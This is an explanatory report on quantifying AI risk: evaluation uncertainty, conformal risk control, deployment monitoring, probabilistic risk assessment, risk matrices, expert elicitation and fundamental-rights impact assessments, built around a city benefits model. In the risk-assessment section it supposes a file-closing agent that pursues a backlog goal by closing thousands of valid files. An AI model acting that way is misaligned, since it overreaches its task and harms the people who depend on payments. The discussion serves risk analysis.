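Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a similar pattern in programming tests. They gave 16 models 99 problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 per cent of the problems. Counting every run as a separate test would make the confidence interval for performance on new problems about half as wide as it should be. Unlimited reruns could narrow the correct interval by only 14 per cent for the typical model. They advise running each problem two or three times, to see how consistent the model is, and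 spending the rest of the budget on more problems. The figures come from one benchmark with fairly little randomness in the models' answers, so reruns may help more elsewhere.

The same interval was about twice as wide as it needed to be for measuring only how well a model does on those 99 problems. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, on the wider population of similar questions. The city needs generalized accuracy, because next year's applicants will not be the people in the test. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, much of the literature reports a model's score without any margin of error.

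Checking a model's output with a different model is better than rerunning the same one, but the check is still not independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models answered questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Across four data sets, the errors of two different models had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.60, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. So if the city bought a second model from another company to check the letters, both models could still make the same mistakes.

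### Conformal risk control

So far the city has measured the error rate of a model whose settings someone else chose. It can also choose the settings itself to meet an error rate it is willing to accept. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this without knowing how the model works.

Suppose the city wants to stop payments on at most 5 per cent of correct applications. The setting it can change is the score at which it stops a payment. A higher threshold is stricter, because the model needs to be surer of an error. The city proceeds as follows:

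1. It collects *n* correct applications that the provider did not use to build the model. These are the calibration cases. Here *n* is 999.
2. It defines a *loss* for each case, which is 1 if the city would stop the payment and 0 if it would not. The largest possible loss, *B*, is 1.
3. For each possible threshold, it calculates the average loss over the calibration cases.
4. It chooses the least strict threshold that satisfies

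*n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ target*

With these numbers, 0.999 × average loss + 0.001 must be at most 0.05, so the average loss can be at most about 4.9 per cent, or 49 of the 999 cases.

| Threshold | Calibration cases stopped | Left side of the formula | Meets the 5% target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (current) | 74 | 7.5% | No |
| 35% | 61 | 6.2% | No |
| 40% | 49 | 5.0% | Yes |
| 45% | 36 | 3.7% | Yes |

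The city picks 40 per cent, so it can expect to wrongly stop at most 475 payments a year instead of 700. It will also miss more errors, and the method does not limit how many.

The extra term *B*/(*n* + 1) allows for the next applicant, whose result the city does not know yet. In the worst case, the city wrongly stops this payment too, which makes 50 wrongful stops among 1,000 people. If the next applicant is no different from the other 999, an assumption statisticians call *exchangeability*, any of the 1,000 was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is among the 50 is at most 5 per cent. This assumption does not require the model to be accurate or its scores to be calibrated.

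The proof also requires that the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. A loss that counts only wrongly stopped payments meets this condition. One that also counted missed errors would not, because missed errors increase as the threshold gets stricter, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to such losses, provided that the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable, which roughly means that adding one calibration case makes little difference.

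In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a model that outlines growths in images of the gut, and set a target of missing at most 10 per cent of each growth's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss was 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but some splits came out above 10 per cent. The guarantee allows this because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states, it averages over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. An unlucky calibration set of 999 applications could therefore leave the city with a true rate of 6 per cent.

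The guarantee also applies to the average across all applicants. Suppose that, at the new threshold, the city wrongly stops payments to 228 of 1,900 movers (12 per cent) and 247 of 7,600 other people (3.25 per cent). That is 475 of 9,500 people overall, or exactly 5 per cent, so the city has met its target.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method for controlling several risks at once, which the city can apply to groups. It calculates a threshold for each group separately and uses the strictest one for everybody. If 199 of the calibration cases are movers, the threshold may stop at most 9 of them. The rate for everyone else will then be far below 5 per cent, and the city will catch fewer errors. The city could instead keep a separate threshold for each group, but it would then treat people with the same score differently, which may be unlawful for some groups. Either way, if a group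 has fewer than 19 calibration cases, no threshold can satisfy the formula, even one that stops nobody in the sample, so the method uses the strictest setting available.

### When the applicants change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. It breaks the assumption that the next applicant resembles the calibration cases. Suppose the city clears a large housing estate, and the share of movers among correct applicants doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. If the rates stay at 12 per cent for movers and 3.25 per cent for everyone else, the overall rate rises to 6.75 per cent, even though the model and the threshold are unchanged.

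The city can correct for this shift if it knows the new shares. Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each calibration case by how much more or less common such cases have become. The city would count each mover twice and each of the others 0.75 times, then recalculate the threshold.

Reweighting works only if similar applications still have similar results. It would not help after the rule change on partners' incomes, which raised the rate of wrong flags from 7.4 to 10 per cent, because the old files contain no forms filled in under the new rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a limit that holds for arbitrary shifts, but it adds a penalty for every calibration case. With 999 cases, a difference of one part in ten thousand between each old case and the new one raises the guaranteed limit from 5 to about 15 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but the city could not rely on that.

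The guarantee also no longer holds when the model is updated, even if the applicants stay the same. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) improves on the original method but still assumes a fixed model. The city needs to recalibrate after each update. It should also run the old and new versions on the same applications, because a direct comparison depends less on which applications are sampled. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the calculations for these paired comparisons between language models.

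### Monitoring after deployment

Test results cover only the conditions tested, so the city has to keep measuring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe what makes this difficult. Correct answers to compare the outputs with often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. Practitioners also said they had no agreed baselines and no thresholds for when a change should trigger a review. The report collects problems and open questions but does not design a monitoring scheme.

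If the share of movers or the average score jumps, the city knows immediately that the applicants have changed. To find out whether the model now makes more mistakes, it has to wait about two months for the investigations to finish. Even then, caseworkers who rely too much on the model can make its results look better than they are.

To track missed errors, the city also needs to check a random sample of unflagged applications, which it can do without stopping anyone's payment. If it checks 200 and finds 4 errors, the confidence interval for the error rate is 0.8 to 5 per cent. Across 9,000 unflagged applications, that is about 70 to 450 missed errors, so the city would need a much larger sample to notice if the number doubled.

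An alarm also takes time to distinguish a real change from chance. The model normally flags about 19 applications a week, but chance alone can move the count anywhere from 11 to 27. After the rule on partners' incomes changes, the average rises to 24, which is still within that range. Over three months, the city would normally expect about 220 to 280 flags, but it now gets about 310, which is clearly too many to be chance. By then, the city has wrongly stopped about 60 more payments than it would have under the old rule.

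## Can rare or unprecedented AI harms be given a probability?

The city can count wrong flags because the model produces hundreds of them a year. But the AI agent that closes duplicate files could one day close thousands of valid ones, and the next payment run would then leave out all 8,000 people who live on the benefit. If no city has had such an accident, there is no past frequency on which to base a probability.

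The agent's own clean record is little help in estimating the probability of a mass closure. After three years without one, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the yearly probability is still 63 per cent. By the rule of three, the city would need about 300 clean years to bring that limit down to 1 per cent. It could reach that total by adding three clean years from each of 99 other cities, but only if they all used similar agents in similar ways. And if the provider updates the agent every few months, most of the record comes from versions no longer in use.

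Records of AI incidents in general also have gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the largest risks from advanced AI. Participants worried that developers publicise good results and leave out failures. Many records show that an incident happened but not what the AI system did, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that records of attacks quickly go out of date.

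Data is scarcer in some fields than in others. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports, while experts on biological attacks must reason about events that have not occurred. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem, which they solved by splitting a rare accident into steps that are easier to estimate.

### Multiplying the steps

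The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of this approach, which engineers call *probabilistic risk assessment*. It used diagrams called *fault trees*, which start from an accident and trace back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and *event trees*, which start from an initial failure and trace what might happen next.

For the mass closure, one path through the event tree has three steps:

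1. During the year, an update changes what the agent treats as a duplicate (probability 0.5).
2. If that happens, a member of staff lets the agent work through all the files at once (0.2).
3. If that happens too, nobody notices before the payment run (0.1).

The probability of the whole path is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 per cent a year. The city has some basis for each number because it has seen updates go wrong and staff skip checks, even though it has never seen the accident itself.

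The errors in these numbers also multiply. If each number may be too high or too low by a factor of two, the answer could be anywhere from 0.125 per cent (0.25 × 0.1 × 0.05) to 8 per cent (1 × 0.4 × 0.2), which is 64 times as high.

The extremes are less likely than the middle if the errors are independent. Suppose the true value of each step is equally likely to be half or double the estimate:

| Steps whose true value is double the estimate | Probability of the accident | Chance of this case |
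|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125% | 1 in 8 |
| One | 0.5% | 3 in 8 |
| Two | 2% | 3 in 8 |
| All three | 8% | 1 in 8 |

The average of these cases is about 1.95 per cent, nearly twice the original estimate, because doubling adds more than halving takes away. But if the assessor is too optimistic about the office, all three estimates will be too low. If the errors always go in the same direction, only the two extreme cases remain, and the average rises to about 4 per cent.

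The steps themselves can also be linked. Suppose the office is short of staff a fifth of the time. Staff are then more likely to let the agent loose on all the files (0.6, against 0.1 at other times) and less likely to notice the result (0.3 against 0.05 for missing it). Averaged over the year, these still give the original 0.2 and 0.1. But the two failures now tend to happen together, and the probability of the accident is 2 per cent instead of 1:

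0.5 × (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.02

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram for calculations of this kind. Each point is an event or condition, each arrow shows a dependency, and each point has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of the things it depends on. The city can also update the result as it learns more. For example, if it learns that the office is short of staff, the probability rises to 9 per cent.

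These tables grow quickly. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent an attacker and a defender who react to each other. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

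### Probabilistic risk assessment adapted for AI

Nuclear engineers know most of the parts that can fail, but an assessor of a general-purpose AI system has no such list, so the first difficulty is deciding which paths to harm should be given probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structured search for these paths. Like STPA, the method can miss some, but unlike STPA, it leads to probabilities.

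The assessor samples the space of possible hazards using four groups of system features that the framework calls *aspects*. *Capabilities* are what the system can do, such as editing records in bulk. *Domain knowledge* is the information it has about a field, such as the benefit rules. *Affordances* are the tools, access and surroundings that let it act, such as a connection to the payment system. *Impact domains* are the areas of life that harm can affect, such as people's finances or a country's infrastructure.

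For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that aspect were as strong as is plausible and everything else stayed the same. For the agent's access, the city would ask what could happen if the agent could change every file, and would directly identify the mass closure as a possible harm.

The assessor also considers harm from incompetence, such as misjudging duplicates, and harm from competence. For example, an agent told to reduce the backlog might correctly find that closing files is the fastest way to do it. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that standard measures such as accuracy detect harm from incompetence much more easily than harm from competence. Finally, the assessor looks at pairs of aspects, since bulk editing may be harmless until someone connects the agent to the payment system.

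The next task is to model the path from hazard to harm, both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. If the city works backwards from 8,000 unpaid people, it might find a path that doesn't involve a faulty agent, such as the bank rejecting the payment file. The framework also lists ways that harm spreads or grows, such as correlation, where many organisations depend on similar systems. If 40 cities use the same agent, one bad update could stop payments in all of them in the same week, leaving no neighbouring city with staff to spare.

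The assessor then assigns each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The highest likelihood level covers chances between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1, and the lowest covers chances below one in a trillion. The bands are wide because Wisakanto and colleagues think that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. For every scenario, the assessor records the evidence, the assumptions, possible biases and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong. A reader who doubts the 1 per cent estimate can see that it depends on staff usually noticing a mass closure.

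Assessors working in a team first make separate estimates, then compare their reasons where they disagree. They keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. This guards against underestimating a risk, but it produces a cautious figure rather than a best guess, and a larger team will tend to produce a higher one. The summary report also shows the highest risk level among the scenarios. If the city had ten scenarios at the top level and fixed nine, the reported level would stay the same, although a separate tally of scenarios would show the improvement.

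The framework is designed for breadth rather than depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems sensible for a first survey of a new system, but there is still little evidence that it works. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework and liked how it breaks down scenarios, but the 2025 paper describes the tool as an early spreadsheet in initial user testing. The paper reports no trial of whether two teams assessing the same system reach similar results, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the estimates may not be perfectly reproducible.

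### What a risk matrix can get wrong

The framework uses a table, called a *risk matrix*, to convert each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a single risk level from 0 to 9. NIST's security guide uses one too. Risk matrices are popular because they are easy to read, but the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

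The simplest matrix has two levels on each axis. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk is rated high if both are high, medium if one is, and low if neither is.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.02 | Medium | 0.0102 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | Low | 0.2401 |

An organisation that follows the ratings would deal with A first, although its expected loss is about 24 times smaller.

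These two risks sit very close to the cut-off, so the example might look contrived. But the problem is general where the likelier harms are also the milder ones. Take three risks whose probability and severity add up to 0.75:

| Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

In every set of risks along that line, the risk with the lowest rating has the largest expected loss. Choosing at random would do better than following the matrix. Lists of AI risks often have roughly this pattern, with frequent small errors at one end and rare disasters at the other.

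Adding levels makes the matrix less crude but does not remove the problem. If the upper end of every band on both axes is ten times the lower end, two risks in the same cell can differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100. A control that cut the probability of a mass closure from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent would, like the login code, leave the rating unchanged. An assessor who has a range for the probability should therefore report that range and use the matrix, if at all, only to display the results.

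### Expert estimates and simulation

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has gone further towards exact numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out its method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate how much more damage criminals would do with the help of AI.

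The method starts from a formula with four factors:

*expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success*

The factors are multiplied, so if AI raised each of the four by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06). To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, the modellers split the attack into steps and estimate the probability that each succeeds if the previous one did.

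The modellers first estimate what every factor would be without AI, using past cases and threat reports. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task in a standard test, or *benchmark*, but usually failed at harder ones. Asking about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating benchmark scores to risk. When a new model comes out, the modellers can look up its score on the curve without questioning the experts again, at least until models solve the whole benchmark.

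The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The exercise covered only one of the nine scenarios, an extortion attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert had up to 50 estimates to make, across ten factors and five tasks. For each, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by experienced forecasters, and estimated again on their own. This is a form of the *Delphi method*, which lets people learn from each other's arguments without having to agree. One such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

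A computer combines the experts' answers by running a simulation as in FAIR, but each run takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. This is because a person who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert doubled the estimate for every step in the city's chain and another halved it. Drawing from one expert at a time would give either 8 or 0.125 per cent, which are the experts' own answers. Mixing their estimates step by step would mostly give 0.5 or 2 per cent, which neither expert believes.

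The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI in the question became more capable. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should arguably also give a wider range. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range was 0.8 for some experts but only 0.08 for others. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. In the combined result, a minority of very high estimates pulled the average damage above the middle half of the simulated values.

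For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five cybersecurity specialists. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The simulated specialists' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did, but this may only be because they all came from the same model.

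In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two it appeared to lower it, partly because the language model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for attacks without AI. This removed some very high values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, which seems right. The results are more useful for finding which factors experts disagree about most.

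Some evidence suggests that expert review can catch mistakes. The researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. But this test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that expert estimates may be necessary where data are scarce, but that researchers have so far done little to explore the limits of such estimates for advanced AI.

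### The case for numbers and the case against

Numbers are useful partly because other people can show them to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and real losses barely change, the people who built it have to explain why. A prediction of a "significant" increase can be defended after almost any outcome. Numbers also help people find the source of a disagreement. Two managers who argue about whether a mass closure is "unlikely" could estimate the probability of each step, and may find that they agree on the first two and differ only on whether anyone would notice.

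As with the login code, rough numbers can be enough to make a decision. If a mass closure would cost the city 2 million euros in emergency work, the range from 0.125 to 8 per cent gives an expected cost of 2,500 to 160,000 euros a year. If the city counts only its own costs, a safeguard that prevents the accident for 2,000 euros a year is worth buying at any probability in that range. One that costs 50,000 euros a year pays for itself only if the probability is above 2.5 per cent, so the city should try to improve its estimates before buying it.

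The case against numbers is strongest under *deep uncertainty*, where people disagree about which scenarios are possible as well as how likely they are. The range from 0.125 to 8 per cent covers errors in three steps, but not a fourth step or a path that nobody thought of. If the path the city knows about has a probability of 1 per cent and an overlooked path has a probability of 2 per cent, the true total is about 3 per cent, and refining the first estimate will not reveal the second. Bayesian networks can include a *leak*, an allowance for causes outside the model, but somebody would have to guess its size. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

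They also acknowledge that their method cannot handle entirely new kinds of attack and probably underestimates risks where a few disasters cause most of the damage. The experts gave ranges for the average damage, which is hard to judge by intuition when it depends on an event that happens once in a century.

The estimates are also difficult to test against reality. Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions in advance for experiments that measure how much AI helps people with a task. With real attacks, the AI models and the pattern of crime are changing at the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused a rise in attacks. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to find out how they would have done without it. A probability of 1 per cent for a single city is almost impossible to test, because a decade without an attack would be quite likely whether the true figure was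 1 per cent or 5 per cent.

Some safeguards are worth having whatever the probability of harm. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, look for them by dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They argue that this is particularly useful for general-purpose and experimental AI, whose risks are often hard to analyse either before or after release. Reducing the hazard may mean withdrawing a product, as several countries did with asbestos. Reducing exposure means keeping people away from the hazard, such as by closing a bridge that shows signs of failure. Reducing vulnerability means making the harm easier to withstand, as shelters and evacuation plans do near a volcano.

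For the mass closure, the city could reduce the hazard by taking away the agent's power to close files. It could reduce vulnerability with an emergency fund that pays people the same day. To reduce exposure, it could limit the agent to 100 files at a time and have someone check each batch before the next one starts.

| | If the probability is 0.125% | If the probability is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (8,000 people exposed) | 10 people a year on average | 640 people a year on average |
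| Limit of 100 files | 0.1 people | 8 people |

Even at the highest probability, expected harm with the limit is lower than expected harm without it at the lowest probability. The city can therefore adopt the limit without settling how likely the accident is. It still has to imagine a mass closure before it would think of limiting the batch size. If the limit made the agent too slow to be useful, the city would again have to weigh that loss against the probability of the accident.

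### The EU code of practice

The EU already expects developers of the most advanced AI models to make estimates of this kind. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to the duties that the AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models classified under the Act as posing a *systemic risk*, meaning roughly that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the AI; and harmful manipulation.

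Developers who sign the code agree to model how each risk could lead to harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers. The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define that term, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus in 2026 on what it means. One developer could therefore report that a disaster is "unlikely" while another reports a probability of 2 per cent a year, and a regulator would have trouble comparing the two estimates.

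The leading developers' safety frameworks mostly measure what a model can do. A framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer tests the model and adds safeguards if it reaches a threshold. Murray and colleagues object that such a framework never measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. The tests also don't measure how many people would misuse the model or how well their targets could defend themselves.

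Developers can test for a capability before release, which gives capability thresholds a practical advantage over yearly probabilities of disaster, which nobody can test. But it is difficult to turn evidence of a capability into a probability of harm. Jackson and colleagues say benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but not how likely or how harmful its use would be. They also describe a proposal to use Bayesian networks to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a set level of harm. A high enough probability would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

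California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over 1 billion dollars in damage. This makes the severity fairly clear but not the probability, since "plausibly" could cover one in ten or one in a million.

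## How is harm to affected people rated?

The city can estimate the probability that an entitled applicant will be left without money, but that probability doesn't measure how bad the loss is for her. The city also has to compare this harm with other kinds, such as a leaked address or closer scrutiny of people born abroad. Security analysis would convert them all into a cost to the city. Several governments and legal scholars have instead proposed ratings based on the harm to the affected people. Their proposals differ on which facts matter and whether a good result on one topic can make up for a bad result on another.

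### Canada's points

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials to make them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, dated 28 May 2026. It is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Each answer about risk adds points:

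| Topic | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover people's rights, health and finances, how long the effects of a decision last, and whether anyone can reverse it. The department adds up its points to get a raw score. Safeguards earn up to 77 points in a separate score. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it takes 15 per cent off its raw score; otherwise, it takes off nothing.

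Since 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6, the reduction starts at 62 points. Suppose the benefits model has a raw score of 60:

| Safeguard points | Share of maximum | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 |
| 61 | 79.2% | 60 |
| 62 | 80.5% | 51 |
| 77 | 100% | 51 |

The score falls by nine when a department reaches 62 of the 77 points, and no other point changes it. A department could get this reduction without consulting anyone, because consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points.

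The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels. Level I goes up to 25 per cent, Level II to 50, Level III to 75 and Level IV to 100. The level determines some of the safeguards that the department must have, such as the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions. Reducing a raw score of 60 points (35.5 per cent) to 51 (30.2 per cent) leaves the system at Level II. With a raw score of 90, the reduction moves the system from Level III (53.3 per cent) to Level II (45.3 per cent), so a single safeguard point could exempt the department from some of the stricter requirements.

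Adding up the topics causes a bigger problem, because systems with very different effects on people can get the same total. The impact and decision questions are together worth up to 60 points, so a system with the worst possible answers to all of them, and no points elsewhere, would be rated Level II ("moderate impact"). In reality, a system that harmful would score points on other topics too. But a system with hardly any effect on people could also reach 60, mostly from questions about its data.

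Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, similarly criticised an earlier version for giving little weight to fundamental rights and merging the effects on different rights into one total. He also found no evidence for the figures of 80 and 15 per cent. The government has since changed the points but kept both figures. The impact questions' share of the available points has fallen from a third to 31 per cent.

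The tool also requires a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for questions about safeguards but lenient for questions about risks. A department that cannot find out how an opaque model works may get a lower risk score than one that investigates and reports a problem.

In the tool's favour, departments must publish their results, so outsiders who think a system's level is too low can check the answers and say which ones are wrong. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps officials prioritise employment insurance files show a raw score of 30 and 29 safeguard points. The assessment, completed with an earlier version of the tool, put the system at Level I, which required no peer review and no notice to the people concerned.

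### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, has its own method, called HUDERIA, for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute in the UK drafted the original proposal in 2021. As Mantelero describes it, the assessor gave a harm up to 6 points for severity, based on its gravity and the number of people affected, and up to 4 for likelihood, then added the two scores.

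Under this rule, a harm with 5 points for severity and 1 for likelihood gets the same total as a harm with 3 for each. Multiplying the points instead would give 5 and 9. Either rule might be defensible, but Mantelero objected that the proposal did not explain why severity should count for more than likelihood in exactly this ratio. The proposal also assumed that the gravest harms are always irreversible and that lesser harms don't last as long, although lesser harms can also be permanent.

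Mantelero's objection to how the proposal counted people matters more for the city. The proposal used fixed bands, and the lowest ran from 1 to 10,000 people. The city has 10,000 applicants, so the model would be in the lowest band even if it stopped every payment. Mantelero would instead use the share of the relevant group that is affected. He gives the example of a health system that discriminates against people with a rare disease. If only 5,000 people have the disease, the system gets the lowest rating for numbers even if it harms all of them.

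A rating that uses only the share of correct applications wrongly flagged can also mislead. At a wrong-flag rate of 7.4 per cent, the city stops payments to 700 people, while a national agency with five million correct applications would stop payments to 370,000. Both would get the same rating, so an assessor should report the number of people as well.

The adopted version, the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), no longer has a fixed sum. It asks assessors to consider four things for each possible harm. *Scale* is how serious the harm would be. *Scope* is how many people it would affect and for how long. *Reversibility* is how far those people could return to their earlier situation, and *probability* is how likely the harm is. Assessors also consider whether some groups are more exposed than others. In one example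 close to the city's case, people on low incomes may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits.

The methodology lets users decide how to combine the four, whether by a calculation, a matrix or a set of written rules. It suggests that whatever method they choose should account for both grave harm to a few people and milder harm to many. This avoids the arbitrary weights of the 2021 proposal, but two careful users could rate the same model differently, as they could under the draft EU risk standard. The guidance is also voluntary. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the Council's Committee of Ministers approved supporting resources in February that help users collect information about a system and its context.

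HUDERIA also has assessors ask early whether anyone should build or use the system, given its risks and the alternatives. The Dutch government's assessment links this question directly to the rating.

### The Dutch assessment

Utrecht University developed the Dutch assessment, known as IAMA, for the interior ministry in 2021. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version. *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (Digital Government, 2026) reports that the update reflects experience within government and aligns the assessment with the AI Act. A team of four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, works through the questions together in sessions totalling about five hours. The lawyer does further research between meetings.

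The team lists the rights that the system could realistically affect, then checks whether a specific law or court decision already settles the matter. Equal treatment law, for example, has its own tests for when an organisation may treat groups differently. If the law gives a clear answer, the team doesn't need to grade the harm.

If the law leaves the question open, the team grades how serious the infringement is. It considers how close the affected part of the right is to basic values such as dignity and autonomy, and how much of the right would remain. An output restricts a right only a little if staff can easily correct it, and a great deal if it causes lasting damage.

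| | Limited restriction | Far-reaching restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the core of the right | Often medium | Serious |
| Further from the core | Light | Often medium |

Two months without benefits would deprive someone with no other income of most of what the right to social assistance is meant to provide, so the team would probably rate the harm as serious.

The grade determines how strong the city's reasons have to be. A serious infringement is justified only if the model is very effective and there is no real alternative, while a light one requires only a small improvement and a brief look at the alternatives. If the team isn't satisfied, it has to rethink its plan. The benefits model would probably fail this test, because the city could keep paying people during the investigation and still find the same errors. That change would make the infringement less serious, and the team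 could then grade it again.

Finally, the team weighs the interests the system serves against those it harms, and writes its advice. A politician or senior official then decides, and must explicitly accept or reject any residual risk. Gerards and colleagues concede that this weighing can never be completely rational, because it is hard to say objectively how much something like privacy counts against a cost saving.

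Mantelero made two criticisms of the 2021 version, and both still have some force. One is that a grade for seriousness does not fully measure risk without a probability. In the new version, the team sets aside unrealistic effects. When it weighs the interests, however, it has to consider how likely the benefits are but only how "concrete" the harms are.

He also argued that the Dutch method puts fundamental rights on the same level as ordinary interests. For instance, saving money does not justify the intrusion of tracking drivers in real time. The final weighing still includes the organisation's own costs, but the team has to consider effectiveness and necessity first. It should therefore already have rejected an infringement that saves money but serves no necessary purpose.

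### Article 27 of the AI Act

From 2 December 2027, a city that wants to start using a model like this one will need a *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA), which examines how an AI system may affect each of people's rights. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry one out. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) lists these deployers as public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers.

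The deployer has to describe:

- how it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harms those people risk
- how staff will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire for the assessment on 16 November 2026. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and it follows the structure of the article. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and report the results to the market surveillance authority. They must finish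 the assessment before they start using the system, and update it if the facts change.

Article 27 does not specify how to judge the size of a risk. The Act defines risk in general as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not explain how to measure either for a right such as non-discrimination. Mantelero's paper proposes a method.

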